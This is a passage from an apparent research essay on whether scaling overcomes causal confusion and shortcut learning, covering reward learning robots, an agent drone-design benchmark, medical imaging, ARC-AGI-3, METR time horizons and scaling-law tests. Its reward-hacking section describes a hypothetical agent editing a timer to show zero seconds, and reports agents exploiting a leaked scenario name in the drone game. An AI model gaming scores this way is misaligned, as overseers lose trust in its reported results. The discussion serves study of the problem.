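| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the recorded feeding runs, the spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have learned to reward a shorter distance. The two rules almost always agree on the recordings, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. Through practice, the robot found behaviour on which the rules differ, and the reward model gave that behaviour 277 points, compared with 124 for a robot that had trained on the true reward and nearly always fed the patient.

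Here interaction made a harmless error harmful. The reaching robot is an even clearer case. Speed correlated only slightly with reward in the recordings, but it can grow very large, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

Hiding a cause from the reward model was similarly harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping any food on it, and its success rate fell from 97.3 to 4 per cent. A robot that also could not observe the food still succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward. The failure therefore came from the reward model, which could not learn to evaluate the task correctly without observing the food.

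The evidence on model size counts against scaling, but less strongly than it first appeared to. The abstract of an early version, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), described this type of learning as "non-robust to spurious features and increasing model capacity". The full paper says only that a larger reward model does not necessarily lead to a better robot. On the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model solved the problem. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network already had the information needed to compute this, but seems to have learned simpler patterns instead.

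### Agents that design their own experiments

Language models already know something about causes and experiments, so they might avoid these traps without further training. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models design a drone by dividing protection among seven parts. Each model could send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 drones.

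The agent sees damage only on the drones that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to survive. Many returning drones therefore have broken antennas, which wrongly suggests that the antenna needs more protection. In another family, altitude predicts failure only because a hidden factor, electromagnetic interference, determines both.

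The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, kept 68 per cent of its drones alive, compared with 78 to 85 per cent for the best possible designs. Submitting the starting design unchanged kept 49 per cent alive. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8 per cent at its ordinary reasoning setting, 67.8 per cent at a higher one and 65.4 per cent at the highest, while the optimum was about 82 per cent. These differences are much smaller than the variation within each model's results, so they are not evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

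The gap to the optimum may partly come from the small number of drones. If an agent sends 20 at a time and the true survival rate is 70 per cent, the observed rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers calculated the optimum from the hidden rules of the game, and their simple baselines do not show how close an ideal experimenter could get with 200 drones. It is harder to excuse the agent for trying a suitably weak antenna and then submitting a stronger one, which happened in about a tenth of the sessions in the antenna scenarios. In one session, Opus 4.5 saw 70 per cent survival with the right antenna setting and went back to a worse one.

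The models' written explanations were poorer than their designs. Other language models graded the explanations and credited them with causal reasoning in only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions. Understanding the causes had some practical value. Among agents whose trial designs had 75 to 85 per cent survival, those that explained the causes correctly did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the rest did 4.5 points worse.

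Removing the bias in which drones the agent could observe raised survival by 8.7 points for agents that ran their own trials and by 7.2 points for models that received all the data at once. The bias thus seems to have hurt the interactive agents slightly more, even though they could test whether antennas matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent misled by early data chooses trials that produce more misleading data, which resembles what happened to the imitator at the slot machines. The difference is small and the two set-ups differed in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

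### Practice on simulated causes

If ordinary training gives models too little practice reasoning about causes, developers can generate more exercises. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) used a language model to write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running a program with one variable forced to a new value gives the right answer to a "what would happen if" question, so the supply of exercises with reliable answers is almost unlimited. The variables had four-letter nonsense names, which prevented a model from relying on what it already knew about drugs or weather.

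The researchers let Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, attempt the exercises and then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy on new systems rose from 14.7 to 39.2 per cent, not far below GPT-5.5's 44.7 per cent. Within the range tested, results kept improving as the researchers added exercises. A somewhat larger Qwen model learned about as well from exercises it had written itself as from exercises written by GPT-5.

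The skill carried over only partly to systems with medical content, where accuracy rose from 18.3 to 31.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 60.9 per cent, and a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 39.6 per cent without this practice. General improvements in models helped more with the medical questions than the practice did, which gives some support to the advocates of scale.

The exercises also leave out the hardest part of the drone game, where the designer has to discover the causal rules. Astorga and colleagues give the model the complete rules and ask it to work out their consequences. They warn that success does not guarantee that a model has learned mechanisms that hold everywhere. A natural extension would hide the rules and make the model experiment to find them, as Lampinen and colleagues did with five variables.

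### Repair or replacement

Interaction corrects a shortcut when the shortcut soon leads to a bad result and the reward penalises that result. A simulated car that brakes only when its own brake light is already on will hit the first pedestrian it meets, and a modest amount of practice should be enough to correct it. Scale can reduce the practice needed, because if a network has already learned the right rule from recordings, it only has to be trained to use it. But interaction does not remove a shortcut that the reward leaves unpenalised, and it can strengthen one that is rewarded by mistake.

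Human supervision has a similar limitation. The people who corrected the game-playing models stepped in when a model got stuck or behaved strangely, which catches capability misgeneralisation. They would have much less reason to step in if a model played well while heading for the wrong place.

Agents can also keep relying on a shortcut that is imperfect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a wider area around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce. The agents learned to value keys, and when keys became plentiful, they routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys gained them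 nothing.

A new environment can also introduce shortcuts that were not in any recording. In early runs of the drone game, a software fault let agents read the name of the hidden scenario. Depending on the model, agents repeated that name in the final report in 20 to 62 per cent of runs, and stronger models generally did so more often. Knowing the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points, far more than any extra reasoning did. Chen and colleagues noticed the fault because some reports contained suspiciously detailed knowledge, and they removed the name before collecting their main results. If a developer had used survival in that game as a training reward, the models would have learned to look for the leaked name.

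## Performance in use, and what it does to forecasts

An experiment can show that a shortcut spoils a system's decisions, as the drone game did. In ordinary use, it is harder to tell whether shortcuts have hurt a system's performance, because most failures have several possible causes and outsiders rarely see the training data. Medical imaging is the best-documented field, since researchers there can test a model on scans from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

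### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

Medical scans carry traces of where and how they were made. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances as sources of shortcuts. A model meant to detect a disease may instead rely on a marker that one hospital leaves on its images, or on a difference in resolution. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cites radiology work by Zech and colleagues in which performance fell when the hospital or imaging method changed.

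Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and pneumonia appears in 30 per cent of those from the first and 2 per cent of those from the second. A model that predicts risk based only on the hospital will rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Medical studies often report this measure, and 76 per cent would look like modest diagnostic skill, but within either hospital the model does no better than chance.

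This cue appeared only when the developer combined the two hospitals' pictures. Adding a second source of data usually helps against spurious correlations, but here it created one. Testing on held-out pictures from the same two hospitals would not reveal the fault.

A patient at the first hospital really is 15 times as likely to have pneumonia, and a doctor there would take that into account, so making the model ignore the hospital altogether would be too simple. According to the review, scanners and hospitals can be linked to how common or severe a disease is, or to how doctors refer their patients. Forcing a model to ignore the scanner or hospital can remove a shortcut, discard useful information, or do both.

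Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images, and adapt it to particular tasks. Even broad pretraining can leave such a model sensitive to which hospital an image came from. The review describes PathoROB, a test of 20 foundation models for pathology, the study of diseased tissue. It used 99,392 small pieces of tissue images from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. Several models' internal representations grouped the images more by centre than by biology.

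The review stresses that a model can represent the centre without using it in a diagnosis. Some of this information may also be present before training. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), on foundation models for brain scans, cites a study called *Site is decodable before pretraining*. If the site can already be identified from an untrained network's output, finding it in a trained network is little evidence of what the network learned in training.

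PathoROB therefore also controlled how closely the centre correlated with the label, and linked greater access to technical cues with errors on the final task. Scanning the same tissue on different machines gives stronger evidence, because the biology stays the same.

These results are evidence against the idea that large-scale pretraining has already solved the problem in medicine. They are weaker evidence about the effect of size, since the 20 models differ in other ways too. They measure errors on collected images, so showing how many patients got a wrong diagnosis would require other evidence.

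### From 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months

General-purpose models have meanwhile improved very quickly, even on tests designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, places an agent in turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out how each game behaves, infer what counts as winning and plan its moves. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.50 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score was on the Standard harness, the software through which ARC Prize connects a model to the games.

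This fits poorly with the critics' expectation that models would go wrong when their own actions create new situations. Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, and on 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. But the games are closed and deterministic, a limitation that ARC Prize's organisers acknowledge, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In a deterministic game, a single trial can expose a false belief about what an action does. The drone designers had to learn from noisy survival rates, and even the best model stayed well short of the optimum.

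Astra's score also depended heavily on how ARC Prize ran it:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Every score in the table comes from the same trained model, so training scale cannot explain why the scores differ.

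OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. With them, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Much of the earlier trouble was lost memory, which a critic could easily have mistaken for a failure to generalise.

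### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate. One way to write the curve is

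$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{k}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h₅₀, is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both describe the difficulty of a task, and neither says how long a model can work unattended.

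METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be 0.83, and the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The four-minute figure is therefore rough, but it shows why a 16-hour horizon may be of little use to someone who needs near-certainty.

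Random slips explain only part of the gap between the two horizons. If every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours instead of 3. Tasks of the same length must differ in some other way that affects whether the model succeeds. METR saw this directly with GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

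A model that relies on a shortcut would fail repeatedly on the same task, since it would go wrong whenever the cue was misleading. But a missing skill or a tool that the model cannot operate would produce the same pattern.

METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it built a longer and more open-ended set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

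Some of the new tasks depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The same agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how well coding agents do the work of the company's researchers. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models.

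Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's rate, although the horizons are much shorter than METR's. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both estimates are imprecise because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimate is only suggestive because 80% lies well outside the range those points cover.

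It does agree with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam calculates that METR-style extrapolations, at 80 per cent success, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. The people METR hires know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour METR task might take an experienced employee much less time. OpenAI's two-hour tasks may therefore be harder. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them, none requires working with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. In its follow-up studies, agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

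### What the gains owe to scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This leaves open why models improved in these ways.

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for its models over several years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Newsroom America likewise credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

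Pretraining may have contributed more to the latest gains, because the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. The loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on, so these comparisons are uncertain. Better data or methods can also lower the loss without a larger model.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation at the company. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's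 use of AI in its own research.

But METR was explaining only the extra speed, so computation may still account for much of the original rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Scaling advocates can fairly count reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as scale too, but the critics' argument is mainly about pretraining. If most of the gains came from reinforcement learning, they show that developers found a way to improve the models, but not that pretraining alone would have produced the same gains.

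The critics cannot count the reliability gap as evidence for their view either, because METR and OpenAI report how often agents fail without separating failures caused by a misleading cue from other failures. Judgement is also hard to train for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. For example, reinforcement learning has little to reward when nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was a good choice.

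### Reward hacking and shortcuts

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a developer asks two agents to make a program run faster. One edits the timer so that it always shows zero seconds, and may know that the program is as slow as ever. The other deletes the program's error checks because doing so made programs faster throughout its training, although the checks take no time in this program. This second agent has followed a shortcut and may believe that it has done the job.

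The two can be hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. The simulated feeding robot earned a high score for moving its spoon past the mouth, but it had no concept of what the designers wanted. It makes more sense to ask whether a language model understood what was wanted, because it may be able to state the user's intention correctly and still do something else.

If a model relies on a shortcut because it understands the task poorly, scaling should help by improving its understanding. A model that knowingly exploits the scorer already understands the task, and scaling may make it better at finding the scorer's weaknesses. In the drone game, stronger models were generally more likely to repeat the leaked name of the scenario in their reports. Counterexamples can correct a shortcut, but knowing exploitation calls for a better scorer or a change in what the model is trying to do.

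Reward hacks can also distort the measurements, because an undetected hack counts as a success and lengthens the measured time horizon. METR searches its runs for hacks with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

Some cases lie in between. An agent trained on tasks that a program can check might learn to treat a job as finished once the tests pass. In real work the tests are often incomplete, so this rule would fail without any intent to deceive. That might explain part of the drop METR saw when it judged the whole result, but the drop alone does not prove it.

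### From loss to particular tasks

Forecasters often begin with the scaling law for pretraining loss, because it is so regular. They then have to turn a predicted loss into a predicted score on some task that people care about. The hope is that the two are related by a simple curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where x is the loss on held-out text, y the score, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to small models.

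Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped abruptly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

The choice of held-out text used to measure loss could reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

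Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, performance changed direction as the models improved in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run their tests, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may reduce it.

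In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues use five model families and twelve benchmarks to explain part of the problem for multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on how it ranks the right answer against a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent and the most probable wrong answer 25 per cent, while a larger model gives them 40 and 45 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

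Several tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that a spurious correlation can make a wrong answer more likely as the model grows. Schaeffer's explanation applies whatever makes the wrong answer likely, however, so an irregular trend alone is not evidence of a shortcut. Such a trend does weaken any forecast that assumes a falling loss will fix a particular fault.

### If the critics are right

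Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability often extend a past trend, such as METR's doubling time. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion. The critics' argument is a reason to widen the uncertainty further, because a trend measured on tasks that resemble the training data may continue smoothly while performance on other tasks does not follow it.

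The delay could be long if fixing the problem requires data that are hard to collect, such as the results of a system's own actions in hospitals or banks. The delay could also matter less than the critics expect. They accept that models might become powerful and widely used without a sound understanding of causes, and that developers might focus on abilities that do not require it.

The critics also see a risk in the opposite direction. If causal confusion is holding a model back and further training removes it, the model could suddenly become competent in many more situations. Retraining the last layer did something like this on a small scale for the Waterbirds networks. The memory settings on ARC-AGI-3 are a different kind of repair, but they also revealed ability that a trained model already had.

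A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of such a jump. Suppose every hour of work carries the same small risk of failure, and that a share s of those failures comes from causal confusion. Removing the confusion would multiply the time horizon by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If half of the failures came from confusion, the horizon would double, which is 3.6 months of progress at METR's latest rate. If nine-tenths did, it would grow tenfold, or about a year of progress. METR's data do not fit a constant risk very well, and the share of failures that came from confusion, s, is unknown, so these figures show only how much the horizon depends on s.

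The jump also requires a repair that works for many cues at once. The fine-tuning on SpuriVerse suggests that this is possible, though with some loss of ordinary accuracy. If developers have to correct each cue separately, the corrections will arrive at different times and together look like ordinary progress, just as sudden drops in loss on individual tokens add up to a smooth curve. Some of these corrections are probably part of the present trend already.

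## Tests that would tell the two positions apart

An experiment can distinguish the two positions only if each side says beforehand which results would count against it. Otherwise, both sides can explain almost any result afterwards. Advocates of scaling can respond to a shortcut in a large model by asking for a larger one, and critics can look for another shortcut when the first disappears.

As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue, evidence can refute a power law for loss but not a promise of unspecified new abilities. It also cannot refute the claim that larger models will eventually stop using shortcuts, or the claim that every large model will have some shortcut. Either claim becomes testable once it specifies a cue, a range of model sizes and a numerical threshold. For example, an advocate of scaling might predict that a model with 100 billion parameters will be wrong about fewer than 20 per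 cent of the crowds that are only sheltering from rain.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also recommend preregistration (publishing the design and hypotheses before running the experiment) and more than one measure of success. They cite a study in which language models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when researchers marked whole answers right or wrong, but gradually when researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Right-or-wrong scoring can also hide a model's progress in overcoming a shortcut. Suppose four models of increasing size take a two-choice test on which the cue always misleads, and they give the right answer probabilities of 5, 25, 45 and 65 per cent. The first three models get every question wrong and the fourth gets every question right, but the loss falls at each step, from 3.0 nats to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4.

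### Rival predictions

| What the training data contain | An advocate expects | A critic expects |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, with a reliable feature in view | Error where the cue fails keeps falling with size | Error levels off, because the remaining gain in average loss is too small |
| No counterexamples | Larger models turn to the reliable feature, having learned it from other data | Error depends on which feature is easier to learn, whatever the model's size |
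| A hidden common cause | Larger models infer the cause from context, and their advice improves too | Forecasts stay near the pooled average, and advice about actions stays wrong |

Critics of the scaling hypothesis disagree about whether scale can handle data with counterexamples to a spurious correlation. In the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, one reader objects that ERM cannot even cope with Waterbirds. Someone defending the post replies that they expect more data and computation to mostly solve that problem, and that the lasting difficulty is unfamiliar situations. Success on data with counterexamples would barely change the mind of a critic who holds this second view. Advocates of scaling should be very worried if it fails there, because this is the case most favourable to scale.

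*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives a mathematical version of what the critics expect when data contain no counterexamples. It analyses a linear model in which the reliable and spurious features are both noisy, and shows that least-squares regression still uses the spurious ones even with unlimited data. But that model learns only from the data it is fitted to, whereas the advocates' case depends on what a network has learned from other data. A fair test should therefore include networks with and without broad pretraining.

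If the cause is hidden and the context gives no clue to it, no learner can improve, so the experiment could not tell the two positions apart. The experimenter should therefore plant clues of known strength and calculate the best possible forecast. In the ice cream example, ten earlier pictures raised the best forecast from 64 to 80 per cent. If larger models moved from 64 towards 80, critics would have to withdraw the claim that ERM cannot adapt its predictions without labels. Advocates would have to stop relying on inference from context if models of every size stayed at 64.

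### Fitting an error floor

The central measurement is the error on cases where the shortcut fails, at several model sizes. The experimenter then fits the curve

$$E(N) = aN^{-\alpha} + e$$

where N is the number of parameters as a multiple of the smallest model's, a is the part of the smallest model's error that scale can remove, α sets how quickly it does so, and e is the floor that scale cannot remove. Here are two invented sets of results:

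| Parameters | Errors approaching a floor | Errors that keep falling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 40% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 25% | 22.5% |
| 100 billion | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| 1 trillion | 21.25% | 12.7% |

In the middle column, the part of the error above 20 per cent halves at each step (a = 20, α = 0.30, e = 20). In the right-hand column, the whole error falls by a quarter at each step (a = 40, α = 0.125, e = 0). Another thousandfold increase in size would bring the errors to 20.2 and 5.3 per cent. The first two rows are identical, so results from two model sizes cannot distinguish the two positions, and many comparisons between released models include only two sizes.

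Three equally spaced sizes are just enough to calculate a floor:

$$e = \frac{E_1E_3 - E_2^2}{E_1 + E_3 - 2E_2}$$

With errors of 40, 30 and 25 per cent, the floor is 20 per cent. If the third error were 24 per cent, the floor would be 15, so a one-point change in that error moves the floor by five points. Even if the experimenter knew the first two errors exactly, she would need about 2,700 test cases to separate 25 from 22.5 per cent by three standard errors. At a trillion parameters, where the curves are further apart, about 200 would be enough.

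Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found this problem in real scaling laws for loss. They fitted curves to independent samples of training runs, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied wildly. They consider such estimates unreliable until the curve begins to level off, so a floor inferred from small models alone should not persuade anyone. They recommend using a few well-separated sizes and holding one out as a check, which takes at least four sizes for a curve with three constants.

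Small networks are also harder to tune. When Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings, 7.9 per cent of them came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Poor tuning can create a false floor. Suppose that with good tuning, the errors at three sizes are 36, 30 and 25 per cent, which imply a floor of zero. If a careless search leaves the smallest model at 40 per cent, the formula gives a floor of 20 per cent. Each size therefore needs its own search, especially since Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate affects reliance on spurious cues.

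A plateau could also be temporary. *Position* (2025), which argues for smaller language models, describes "broken" scaling laws that allow sharp transitions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the usual form of the laws may result from over-constrained fits. An advocate can reasonably expect a flat curve to start falling again, but has to say by what model size. If she predicted that the floor would disappear by a trillion parameters and the error there is still 21 per cent, she should give up the claim for that cue. A critic who predicted that the floor would remain should do the same if the error is 12.7 per cent.

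### What the floor consists of

Some of the remaining error may have causes other than the shortcut. Photographs can be blurred or wrongly labelled, and *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that image classifiers sometimes plateau as they grow. To account for these causes, the experimenter can train a control model on data without the misleading pattern.

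*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes such a control. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance had higher scores. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern and compared it with a model trained on data without the pattern. Repeating this at several model sizes would give two error floors, one for models trained with the pattern and one for models trained without it. If these were 20 per cent and 18 per cent, the shortcut would account for only two points, which would be weak evidence for a critic's position.

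A fall in error can also have two causes. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows, in a simple mathematical model, that worst-group error rises with reliance on the spurious feature and falls with use of the real one. Suppose a small model misclassifies 40 per cent of birds on misleading backgrounds and 20 per cent on plain grey, while a large one misclassifies 25 and 5 per cent. The large model is much more useful, but misleading backgrounds still raise its error by 20 percentage points. A critic would have reason to reconsider only if that gap closed.

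The experimenter should also compare the models' answers case by case. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) trained image networks with between 22,000 and 19.8 million parameters. Of all the images that the smallest or the largest network got wrong, 35 per cent were ones that both got wrong. The figure would have been 42 per cent if the largest network had made no new mistakes, so it must have made some. A falling error rate could hide new shortcuts in the same way.

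### Size, variety and counterexamples

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture and the length of training to the exposure time. Increasing either can bring out finer detail, but only in the part of the sky where the telescope is pointing, so the effect of variety in the training data needs a separate experiment.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of model size by training every model on the same data. Sagawa and colleagues did this with image networks, but trained the large ones until they made no mistakes on the training data. A test meant to apply to pretraining should instead show each model each example about once. If the floor disappears as size alone increases, a critic should accept that larger models can discard this shortcut without new data.

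The experimenter can isolate variety by keeping the number of street pictures at one million and taking them from 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 towns. The share of counterexamples should stay at, say, 1 per cent, because extra towns would otherwise bring in more of them. If only variety lowers the floor, the result supports an advocate who counts varied data as part of scale, but not one who expects larger networks to manage with the same data. If neither size nor variety lowers it, both advocates should reconsider. The comparison must use errors rather than loss, because Lourie and colleagues rely on loss as a guide to ability only where the training data stay the same.

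The length of training matters too. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the fine-tuning data, while accuracy on cases designed to defeat shortcuts kept rising. An experimenter who stopped after three passes could mistake slow learning for a permanent limit on accuracy. The same paper traces the models' robustness to a small number of counterexamples in the training data, so it is worth measuring how many counterexamples models of different sizes need.

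*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) provides a suitable curve. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With few labelled examples, the probes performed near chance on every model. With many, their error levelled off at a floor that was about 14 per cent lower for each doubling of model size. Adapted to shortcuts, with K counterexamples in the training data, the curve is

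$$E(N,K) = F(N) + \big[E_0(N) - F(N)\big]\,\frac{H(N)}{K + H(N)}$$

where E₀ is the error without counterexamples, F is the error with an unlimited supply, and H is the number of counterexamples that achieves half the improvement. Suppose E₀ is 90 per cent and F is 10. A small model with H = 1,000 has an error of 50 per cent after 1,000 counterexamples, while a larger one with H = 100 has an error of 17 per cent.

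If H, the number of counterexamples needed to correct a shortcut, falls steeply with model size, advocates can argue that ordinary web text contains enough counterexamples for most cues. If H stays at 1,000, they lose that argument, because a large model needs as much corrective data as a small one. A fall in E₀, the error without any counterexamples, should persuade critics most, since it would mean that larger models drop the shortcut without seeing it fail.

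### Before and after post-training

Developers should run the same test after pretraining and after each later stage, because fine-tuning can undo a little of the benefit of broad pretraining. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested image networks on photographs that contain a misleading cue but not the object it usually accompanies. The score is the chance that a network rates a picture of the actual object above one of these photographs. A network trained on the standard ImageNet collection scored 0.850. A network of the same design, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 0.931 before fine-tuning on the standard collection and 0.917 afterwards.

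The Tülu 3 comparison tested finished models, so it could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. If larger models rely less on shortcuts after pretraining but the shortcuts return in post-training, critics should object to the post-training data. If models already rely on shortcuts after pretraining, and larger models do so no less than smaller ones, advocates of scaling cannot blame post-training.

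One reader of Kirk and Krueger's post asks whether a model might fail at the start of fine-tuning, learn from its failures and stop being confused. An experimenter could test this by correcting the ice cream model in the cloudy town, then trying it in a third town, where office workers wear shorts all year. If larger models need less correction in each new town, they have learned something general, as advocates expect. If they need the same amount in every town, the critics are right that fine-tuning mainly replaces one correlation with another.

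Each of these tests needs more than one cue. *ModelDiff* (2022) found that pretraining on ImageNet made networks less likely to treat the color yellow, but more likely to treat a human face, as a sign of a landbird.

### Interventions and private tests

*ModelDiff* confirmed both habits by adding yellow squares or faces to pictures and observing how the predictions changed. This shows which cue affects a prediction, provided that nothing else in the picture changes. Yue and colleagues replaced whole pictures, so their score could not separate attention to obstacles from attention to brake lights.

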